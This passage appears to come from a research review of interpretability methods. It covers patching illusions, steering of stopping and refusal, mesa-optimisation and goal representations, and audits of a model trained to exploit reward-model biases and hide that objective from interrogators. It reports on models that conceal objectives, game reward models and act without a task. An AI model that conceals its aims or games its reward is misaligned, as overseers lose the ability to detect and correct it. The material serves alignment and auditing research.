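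The illusion may also explain why researchers can change the facts a model states by editing weights in layers that do not seem to store them. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so researchers cannot tell from its success where the fact was stored.

#### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition would also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

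The definition is open to dispute, even in the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues point out that if its hidden coordinates are rotated, the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair. The network gives no reason to prefer either description. They reply that a real model has separate parts, such as MLPs and the residual stream, and that a similar rotation would have to mix them.

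Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, leave this dispute open but measure how much of an effect the network itself produces. They compare the effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. If researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the changes in the output add up, to a first approximation, to the change from patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

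In the tiny network, patching the whole hidden state from input 3 into the run on input 1 raises the output by 2. Patching only along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ raises it by 4, and patching everything except that direction lowers it by 2. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour directions like this one, even though patching the whole state never raises the output by 4.

Distributed alignment search usually has an objective of this kind. In a small Qwen model reading movie reviews, the direction it found just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole activation. Inside several models, the usual objective also produced effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant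 effect. These effects ran largely through attention.

By this measure, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has an excess, because its effect was larger than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream. The larger effect is not extra evidence for the direction, though it does not make the direction false either.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, so their numbers do not apply to steering. The same comparison would still be useful for a stopping feature. Researchers could patch the whole activation from a game in which the agent quits into a matched game in which it continues. If this patch has no effect but steering along one direction makes the agent quit, steering probably works through a route the network does not normally use. The normal cause could also be spread over several tokens, so the patch should cover all the tokens that differ.

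Training a model towards an internal direction can also make it drift in other directions and become less accurate, as happened with the halt-vector models.

### Backup components

A failed intervention can mislead too, because backup components may make up for what an edit removes. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the betting agent's "Stop" score, but removing it activates a backup that adds 3.5. The score falls by only 1.5, so the feature looks unimportant. To uncover the backup, researchers can remove the feature while holding the later components at their values from the unedited run. The score should then fall by the full 5. They can also test for a backup by removing it together with the feature, which shows whether the behaviour continues without both.

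The drop of 5 is the feature's contribution in normal use, while the drop of 1.5 is the effect an engineer would get by removing it. A feature can therefore be the normal cause of quitting but offer little control over it.

### One behaviour, several directions

If several directions have the same effect, the success of one does not make it *the* stopping direction. Suppose the "Stop" score depends only on the activation's component along a direction $w$ of length 1. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be perpendicular to $w$ and to each other, also with length 1, and consider

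$$u_1 = 0.5\,w + 0.87\,q_1, \qquad u_2 = 0.5\,w + 0.87\,q_2$$

Adding either vector raises the component along $w$ by 0.5, so both have the same effect on quitting. But their cosine similarity is only 0.25, and a description based on $q_1$ may have nothing in common with one based on $q_2$.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are needed to control refusal in a Llama model and a Qwen model. They required that adding the directions produce refusals and removing them suppress refusals, with readable replies in both cases. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but more than one direction could do this. All three ways of computing a direction gave reliable control in Qwen, and two of the three did in Llama.

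The models also refused harmless questions when an instruction told them to refuse everything. Even five directions were not enough for these refusals. In Llama, the benefit of adding more directions levelled off at about three, but removing the directions did not suppress the refusals. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Removing the direction for harmful requests had little effect on the instructed refusals in either model. The two kinds of refusal can look alike but seem to have different causes. Tests that only added directions could have missed this difference.

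Similarly, the direction involved in quitting may depend on why the agent quits. An agent could leave a slot machine because it is short of money, because it has reached its target or because the user told it to stop. A direction built from the first kind of game may have no role in the other two. Removing it in all three would show which kinds of quitting disappear.

One direction can also combine several concepts. Smith and colleagues say their own successful probe may detect harmful requests through a combination of many concepts rather than a single representation of harm. A direction computed from losing games could combine lack of money, a late round and an intention to leave. Researchers can separate these by writing games in which only one of them is present, then measuring how active the direction is in each game and what happens when they remove the direction.

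### The best of a thousand results

Searching through many features or layers and picking the one with the largest measured effect also exaggerates that effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 features that have no effect on quitting, and chance moves each measured rate by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest apparent increase will average about 16 points. If they instead test a single direction that has no effect at 20 layers and pick the best layer, the apparent increase will average about 9 points. When the features do have real effects, the largest measured effect still tends to be too large, because chance helped make it the largest.

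Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the feature, layer and dose on one set of games and reporting the effect on another. *AxBench* chose the steering strength on half of its instructions and scored the replies to the other half. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on layer 32 and kept layer 17 for a later test. *PhysSAE* went further and stored a timestamped record of its predictions and scoring rules before training any of the networks used in the final test.

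An intervention can appear to work when the score has only changed by chance, so researchers need to know how much the score varies without any edit. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to choose which SAE feature to turn up at each token of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's reply. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the score rose from 41.46 to 49.12. Turning up a random SAE feature instead raised it to 45.35, about half the gain. The unedited model's score had a standard deviation of 9.05 over three seeds, larger than the improvement, so these figures are weak evidence that the chosen features control refusal.

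### Damage that looks like stopping

Steering often makes a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that turning up refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even on safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal. In *AxBench*, stronger steering with every method made replies less relevant to the user's instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAE steering as a research tool, call it "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in finished products.

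How researchers count unreadable replies can determine the result of a stopping experiment. Suppose the unedited agent quits in 40 of 100 games. An edit doesn't change the agent's choices but makes a random 30 of its replies unreadable. The agent quits in 28 of the 70 readable replies, which is still 40%. But if the software ends the game whenever it can't read a reply, and those games count as quits, the total rises to 58. Researchers could then conclude that the edit acted on a feature that makes the agent stop, when it only damaged the agent's replies.

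Checking that replies are still readable misses subtler damage. An agent that has become worse at arithmetic or has lost track of its task may write clearly but quit because it can no longer do the work. Researchers can test for this by applying the same edit while the model solves similar problems that have a definite answer and no option to quit. If accuracy falls there, the edit may have caused the quitting by making the agent less capable.

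## Do these features show what a model is optimising for?

A feature can control when a model stops without having anything to do with what the model is trying to achieve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies to find those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because only the person who designed it did any searching.

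Training is also a search, because it looks for weights that do well on a measure the developers chose. If the trained network runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. This objective can differ from the developers' measure. Suppose an agent in a maze earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

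Behaviour alone is poor evidence of a mesa-objective, because an observer can always find an objective that fits what a system did, even if that objective just assigns "1 for the actions it took and 0 for all others". By this standard, a bottle cap would have an objective although it optimises nothing.

The definition is open to dispute. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define". The 2019 paper leaves open whether a system needs internal search to have a coherent objective, and whether search is enough to give it one.

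### A thermostat's off switch

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. Its off switch stops the heating every time, but someone who experimented only with the switch wouldn't learn that the thermostat was set to 20. Holding a warm hand against the temperature sensor also stops the heating, even though the room is still cold. Only the dial sets the target, and turning it to 23 makes the room settle at 23 degrees.

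A stop signal in a language model ends an activity, and an estimate of confidence or progress helps determine when. Editing either can end the activity without changing what the model is working towards.

Habits link a situation directly to an action. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that goals, unlike habits, combine flexibly with new knowledge. Psychologists use this difference to test rats by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot probably has a goal, whereas one that keeps running there is acting out of habit.

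Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through options, so a thermostat is not one, even though it has a target. Similarly, finding a target inside a language model would not show that the model optimises for it.

### Four tests of an internal target

These distinctions suggest four tests. Suppose the betting agent has 100 dollars and is instructed to reach 200, and a winning bet pays three times the stake.

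1. The feature represents an outcome. Something in the activations stands for a final balance of 200, separately from the current balance and from any tendency to bet.
2. It affects how the agent compares options. One win on a 50-dollar bet brings the balance to 200, while a target of 150 needs only a 25-dollar bet. Changing the feature should change which bet the agent rates higher, and not just make it bet more or less.
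3. Changing it redirects behaviour competently. If researchers change the represented target to 150 and leave the prompt alone, the agent should bet 25 dollars and quit when it reaches 150. Betting erratically or quitting early would not count.
4. The redirection works in new situations. On a machine that pays only twice the stake, the edited agent should bet 50 dollars to reach 150.

The second test concerns the order of the options because the size of an internal score means little. As Abel and Ho explain, multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which option ranks highest. A reading of 4.3 on a "value" feature is uninformative until researchers know how the model ranks other options.

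An agent can also have a consistent aim that no set of rewards for single steps can express. Suppose it passes through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and should turn the same way both times. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ those in the second. The good routes earn $a_1+a_2$ and $b_1+b_2$, and the bad ones earn $a_1+b_2$ and $b_1+a_2$. The two good routes together earn the same total as the two bad ones, so they cannot both earn more than each bad route. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem of this kind. A researcher who looked only for a step-by-step reward signal would miss such an aim.

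### Applying the tests to stopping features

None of the features behind stopping, persistence or cheating in language models has passed all four tests.

| Feature | Effect of editing it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Halt vector | Reasoning ends sooner, often with a wrong answer | An outcome other than being finished |
| Value axis | Confidence and backtracking change | An effect on choice: steering towards an option did not make the model pick it |
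| Autonomy vector | The agent acts instead of asking the user | A change in what the agent is working towards |
| "Blissful" and "hostile" vectors | The model's preferences between activities change | A particular outcome, since the vectors make any activity more or less attractive |
| Count of copies left, in a small recurrent network | The network stops one copy early without errors | A comparison between options |

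The emotion vectors do well on the second test, but they work more like a weight on the scales than a target.

The count of remaining copies comes closest to passing the third and fourth tests, because the edit worked on new sequences and the model stayed competent. But the count could be either a target or an estimate of progress. A network would stop at the same point if its target were one copy lower or if its estimate of copies already made were one higher. To distinguish these, researchers would have to separately change the target number of copies and the number already made.

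### Goals in networks that play games

Researchers first looked for goals inside networks that play games, where the goal often has a location on the board. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A regression on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

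Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers laid out like the maze) were active at the location of the cheese. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and editing all 11 channels worked less well than moving the cheese, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edit may also have changed only where the network represented the cheese as being, and not its goal of reaching it.

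It is still hard to predict which goal an agent will pursue outside its training environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with agents that learn to pursue one object, or two different objects in sequence.

#### Chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess network, represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. The experiments followed a single line of play, so they could not show whether Leela compares several lines, as a search algorithm would.

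A network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. In 97.0% of them, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

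The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and Leela's later layers favoured safer play. Steering against that preference recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. In these positions a learned preference for safety determines the move, so an observer who found only the look-ahead would wrongly conclude that Leela plays for the win it has calculated.

#### Sokoban

The most complete case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a network's internal plan affects its moves and improves with more computation, and that the network often moves the player back and forth to gain time for planning.

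Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Using probes, they could read which way the agent intended to push a box from each square. In one puzzle, the agent first planned a tempting route, then dropped it as impossible and switched to a longer one. Editing the representations that the probes read made the agent form and carry out different plans.

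Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Clearing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of that gap came from clearing more channels, but clearing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

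Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. The network's criterion differs slightly from its training reward. The reward deducted 0.1 points per step, but the network's path activations do not record length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects first, and the researchers used this dependence on timing to make it take the longer one.

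The Sokoban network represents outcomes and chooses between plans. Scaling up the weights that extend paths let it solve a board far larger than any in its training. But its objective seems to be in the weights that start paths at boxes and marked squares, so there may be no single activation that researchers could change to give it a different objective. If a language model stored an objective this way, a search for a goal feature could fail even though the model was optimising.

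### Swapping a robot's goal

*Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) reports the clearest redirection of a large model through SAE features. The model was a version of π0.5, which uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm, here in simulation. One scene had two black bowls, and the instruction was to move the one on the stove to a plate.

For "stove" and "wooden cabinet", the researchers found the 16 SAE features most specific to each. At every step, they set the "stove" features to zero and the "cabinet" features to their usual values, but only in the activations for the word "stove". The text of the instruction stayed the same. With this edit at layer 5, the robot moved the bowl from the cabinet in 15 of 20 runs. Here are the results for both directions:

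| Successful runs out of 20 | Layer 0 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stove to cabinet, 16 features per word | 20 | 15 |
| Stove to cabinet, up to 64 features per word | 8 | 11 |
| Cabinet to stove, 16 features per word | 8 | 4 |
| Cabinet to stove, up to 64 features per word | 20 | 2 |
| Random features for the new word | 0 | 0–2 |

The edits could work as well as a new instruction, but the best number of features varied by scene and layer. At layer 5, the best result for this method was 15 of 20. Across six scenes and two types of SAE, the robot completed the original task in 89% of the runs where it failed at the new one. It also relied on features in combination, since removing any one of 40 features from layer 0 nearly always left its success rate at 80% or more.

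SAEs were not necessary. Replacing the goal word's activations with those of the other word worked in 10 of 10 runs at both layers. Adding a fixed difference-of-means vector worked in 5–9 of 10 runs, and doubling the vector raised this to 8–10. Random vectors of the same length never worked.

The depth at which edits work shows how information about the goal moves through the model. The model's language part has layers numbered 0 to 17. Replacing the goal word's activations worked up to layer 6 when the instruction identified a bowl by its location, but only up to layer 2 when it named a different object. Replacing the activations for the whole instruction extended this range very little. When the researchers also replaced the activations for the camera images, the edits worked up to layer 13. By the middle layers, information about the goal has evidently spread from the instruction into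 the representation of the scene, so replacing the goal word's activations no longer works.

This is strong evidence on the first and third tests, since the edited word represents an outcome and changing it makes the robot work skilfully towards a different one. But the goal came from the instruction, and the edit did what changing a word in the prompt would have done. The robot also already performed the new tasks well when instructed, and the experiments did not examine how it compares options. Perales Valdes and Garg have found a place where the model's instructions can be rewritten, but any goal of the model's own might be elsewhere.

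### The goal in a language-model agent

In a language-model agent, goal information is easier to read than to change. Arghal and colleagues used probes to find the goal square in a GPT-OSS-20B agent's activations, and also reconstructed the agent's map of the whole grid. The map was about 75% accurate before the agent reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards, while accuracy in predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Reasoning seems to replace information about the surroundings with information about what to do next.

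On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, though with only four possible moves, some of these matches must be luck. The agent also always collected a key when it needed one to open a door on the way to the goal. Both results fit an agent that pursues a goal with an imperfect picture of the world. But when two routes were equally short, it favoured the one with a useless key. In those cases it reached the goal slightly less often than on an identical grid without the key (71.4% against 75.5%).

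Arghal and colleagues tried to change the agent's moves by patching in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This worked only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the answer. An edit that broad could replace the agent's whole representation of the situation, so it doesn't isolate a goal.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that changing an agent's written reasoning gives much more control over its moves than changing its activations. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from a second decision that had led to a different move. The model gave the second decision's move an average probability of 60–67%, and the first decision's move only 13–17%. A single sentence claiming that the second-best move was correct also often changed the agent's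 choice, including in 62.5% of cases where the model had been at least 95% sure. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

So the agent may compare its options partly in the text it writes. That would still be a search, but the objective would be in the written reasoning, which anyone can read and edit. The text cannot be the whole mechanism, though, because when the researchers made the agent answer early, they found that it had usually settled on a move about halfway through the reasoning, a median of 523 tokens before it committed to that move in the text.

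The same researchers tried to infer the agent's objective directly from its moves. They fitted a score for each position on the grid so that the agent's moves would tend to lead to higher-scoring positions. After the agent had reasoned, these scores predicted 45.2% of its moves from new positions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the inferred objective explains less than half of what the agent does.

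### Planning for a word

A language model can aim for something much smaller than a goal square, such as a particular word later in its text. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count an SAE feature as part of a plan if it meets two criteria:

- The feature's direction promotes a token that the model has not yet written.
- Subtracting the feature early changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the planned one, and removes the planned token from the output.

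The second criterion rules out features that promote a word only at the point where it is written. In one example, Gemma-2-2B wrote a function to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active well before the number appeared in the code. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and its function failed the test.

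They applied the criteria to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and they could not classify the other 36. In some of these, the planned word was already in the prompt, or an edit turned the output into nonsense. Gemma also improvised the rhyme in a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, whereas earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans "rabbit" or "habit" before starting the second line of a similar poem.

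One case resembles a comparison between options. The version of Gemma without instruction training had features for two competing continuations of a formula, one correct and one wrong, and it wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the features for the wrong continuation made the model write the correct formula.

These plans pass the first test and part of the second, but the planned outcomes are very small. A model that plans to write "1" in a line of code does so because the code requires it, which reveals little about any objective that persists across tasks.

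### Acting without a task

If an agent's actions served a goal, removing the goal should usually bring them to a halt. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this by taking situations from the middle of real runs and replacing the task description with "xxxx". The models could still see the earlier actions and the current situation, and the prompt allowed them to ask for clarification. This is how often they acted anyway:

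| Model | Household tasks | Science experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The models acted most often when the situation made the next step obvious. On household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in situations like holding an object next to a shelf, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

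Earlier actions can suggest the task even when it isn't stated. An agent holding a book beside a shelf might reasonably infer that someone wants the book on the shelf, so continuing could still reflect a goal. However, some responses acknowledged that the task was missing and continued anyway.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment avoids this objection. They gave agents a complete new task for which the original run's next action was wrong, and measured how often the agents took that action anyway. In most settings, they did so more often as fine-tuning progressed. In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

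Attention to the task description also fell during fine-tuning, but this is weaker evidence because later tokens can carry information about the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that if the context in training examples is enough to predict the next action, a model can learn to predict it without using information about the task.

Training can reduce the weakness. When the training loss included a penalty for becoming less sensitive to a change of task, Qwen3-8B's average success in unfamiliar settings rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

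### Stored goals or prediction from context?

The main evidence that models hold reusable goal representations comes from the robot. Changing the activations for one word redirected a whole sequence of movements, and the robot usually completed one task or the other. This suggests that the model has general skills for reaching and placing objects that it can apply to whichever goal it represents. The Sokoban network shows that training can produce a system that makes plans and chooses among them, even when nobody designed it to. Language models also plan ahead, at least for single words.

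The opposing view is that when a model pursues a goal, it is predicting from context and has no single stored target. The robot's behaviour offers some support for this. On one set of tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with no instruction at all, so Perales Valdes and Garg had to choose scenes where the instruction mattered. Language agents also continue without a task, collect useless keys and follow reasoning copied from another situation. No one has found one place in a language model where changing a goal reliably changes an agent's plans. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser, but consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

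Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the model's goal. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an objective from the prompt would count if the model represented it and used it to score options. But the risk they describe comes mostly from objectives that training leaves in the network and that nobody asked for. The robot experiment provides evidence about objectives from the prompt, but little about those left by training.

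Researchers could also use the betting agent to test the two views against each other. They could let it read the instruction to reach 200 dollars, then block later tokens from attending to that sentence. If the agent still aimed for 200 on an unfamiliar machine, it would have to be using a representation of the target stored elsewhere. They could also tell the agent halfway through that the casino will confiscate any balance above 150 dollars. If the agent has a goal rather than a habit, it should adjust its bets immediately instead of playing on as before.

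Combining goals would be a further test. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and one of two small pieces, which lie on either side of its path. The rat's best route curves towards whichever small piece it wants. Averaging the two routes sends it straight ahead, past both small pieces, whereas a rat with the combined goal would detour to collect all three pieces. Researchers could add the representations of two goals inside a robot or an agent. If the robot or agent found a sensible way to achieve both, the researchers would have combined goals. If it blended the two sets of movements and achieved neither goal, the representations would be closer to stored actions.

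## Can features expose an objective that a model hides?

Researchers can't easily check whether a search has found a model's objective when nobody knows what the objective is. So they train an objective into a model, teach the model to hide it, and ask people who haven't been told the objective to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran such a test at Anthropic in 2025. Three of four teams found the objective, and an SAE feature led one researcher to it in 90 minutes. However, the feature did this by leading the researcher to a set of documents in the training data, and investigators without those documents have done much worse.

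### Planting the objective

Chatbots often learn from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of replies. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models could have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. They had a language model write documents describing these biases and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, and left out the other five.

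The five held-out biases help show whether the model learned a general aim or only a collection of habits. For example, reward models supposedly prefer poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A model that wanted to please reward models would have a reason to write such verses, even if it had only been trained on the other 47 biases. Training on those 47 made the model exploit the five held-out biases substantially more.

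The researchers also gave the model several news articles and asked a question about one of them. A different article reported a new reward-model bias, such as a preference for blocks of code. The model followed new biases more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians. Versions that had not been trained on the 52-bias documents showed much less of this general behaviour.

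Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including new ones. Under this definition, the model need not represent the objective internally, so winning the game does not require finding an internal optimisation target.

At first the model sometimes revealed its aim when asked, so the researchers made one of the 52 biases a severe penalty for replies that acknowledge flaws in training. They also trained the model against hostile questioning.

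### The blind investigation

To win, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature about reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then related SAE features | 31 |
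| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Hints from the model, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | It did not | Over 70 |

The successful researcher on team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features most active on the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on documents about reward-model biases. Such documents made up only 0.01% of the pretraining sample, but finding them was almost enough to win the game, because a team could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it.

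Team 3 started the model's replies with text about a hidden scratchpad and things not to mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents by luck, through a fictional name used repeatedly by the language model that wrote them.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could not rule out that someone had trained each one directly, which the training data would have disproved. Team 4 had neither the data nor the weights, but team 3 never used its access to the weights, so the lack of data probably explains why team 4 did worse.

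### Did the features reveal a secret?

Marks and colleagues later entered team 1's sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the planted documents came 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the one under investigation, so it could not have extracted hidden information from that model. Perhaps the SAE feature, like the search, had responded only to the topic of AI systems behaving badly.

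SAEs did better when the investigator started from an example of the behaviour. Searching the data with a recipe for a chocolate-filled omelette finds more recipes. But when the model showed another quirk, adding gold's atomic number to a reply about wedding rings, an SAE feature about reward-model biases ranked 18th out of a million. Across 100 ordinary questions, two such features were also active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers thought of checking this marker only after noticing one of the features there, so a blind investigator might not have checked it.

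The effect of these features is less clear. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, states that switching them on and off showed that they cause the model to add chocolate. The paper itself reports more mixed results. The size of the steering effects usually made sense, but the sign often didn't, and for some biases, turning up a reward-model feature made the biased text *less* likely. The features ranked highly only when the researchers made large edits and ignored the sign. This links the features to the behaviour, but turning up a feature that made the model want to please reward models should have increased the behaviour.

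The researchers compared eight techniques in all. Besides the two kinds of data search and three ways of using SAE features, they tried methods that get the model to talk:

| Method | Outputs that revealed relevant information |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant's reply with a hidden scratchpad | 11% |
| Having the model write the user's messages too | 1.2% |
| Having it complete a text about the assistant's strange behaviour | 11.4% |
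| Giving it an empty prompt | 2.4% |
| Adding random noise to its activations | Under 1% |

The scratchpad figure counts any mention of reward models or of training on human feedback, so it is not strictly comparable with the other figures. The result for the empty prompt suggests that training on the documents made the model prone to bring up the subject unasked, which probably helped the other methods too.

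### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They trained it on pairs of replies, one exploiting more biases than the other, instead of using reinforcement learning. It exploited the held-out biases too. After training to resist interrogation, it revealed almost nothing when it wrote the user's messages or completed texts about itself, although these methods had worked on the original.

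They then used a public SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents. Feature 30277, one of the 20 most active on the marker for the assistant's turn, was also active when the model quoted a country's population, wrote unnecessary decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and on the documents about the Oxford study. A shared objective would explain why one feature accompanies such different behaviours. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, and the researchers did not steer with it, so its role is unknown.

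This model may also have less of a general objective than the first. When news articles described new biases, it favoured reward models' biases only slightly over those of others, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In Haiku, the corresponding gap grew by 11 percentage points over training.

In a separate small experiment, the Llama model was told that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature of style, such as bullet points. It complied about equally often in the three cases, in 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of 750 replies each. This is weak evidence against a special aim of pleasing reward models, because any obedient model would tend to follow a preference stated in the prompt. The experiment also judged compliance by crude keyword checks and did not test the model without a stated preference.

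### Features active during concealment

The same released model came with 3,573 pairs of replies to identical conversations, where one reply conceals the objective and the other confesses to it. An independent analysis posted on a forum averaged the model's layer-50 activations over each reply and compared the SAE readings. It reports that 43 of 65,536 features were significantly more active on concealing replies after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The exact count is doubtful because one of the five features it lists as passing has a p-value above the threshold.

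The effect disappeared when the analysis averaged over the whole conversation. The author took this to mean that concealment is localised in the reply, but dilution is a simpler explanation. Both replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so the activations before the reply are identical. If a reply makes up 100 of 1,000 tokens, averaging over all of them shrinks the difference to a tenth, and the SAE may then set a weak feature activation to zero. The code for the main analysis also cuts each text off after 512 tokens. If the analysis of whole conversations did the same, it may have missed some replies entirely.

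This design also cannot detect whether the model decides to conceal its objective before it starts replying, because the conversations are identical up to that point. It compares only how the model processes two finished texts, which differ in wording. For example, feature 53054 responds to openings such as "That's an excellent question", and feature 6725 responds to phrases such as "As an AI language model".

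Running the same pairs through earlier versions of the model helps to show what the features respond to. These are the average readings on concealing replies minus those on confessing replies:

| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After training to exploit biases | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | About 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
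| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The original Llama has no planted objective to hide, yet features 53054 and 57634 already separate the two kinds of reply, so they must partly track wording. The author concluded that features for deflecting questions appear only after training against interrogation. That fits feature 6725, but feature 53054 was present at the start, disappeared and then returned. Feature 33404 looks most like a product of training, but its gap between the two kinds of reply was widest just after training on the documents, when the model still confessed readily. None of the analyses involved editing these features, so nobody knows whether removing one would make the model confess.

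### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation $v$ at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, scaled to the size of the activation $h$ already there:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples, with tasks such as answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting the text next to a passage. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly follow coded instructions, its lead was smaller, 59% to 52%.

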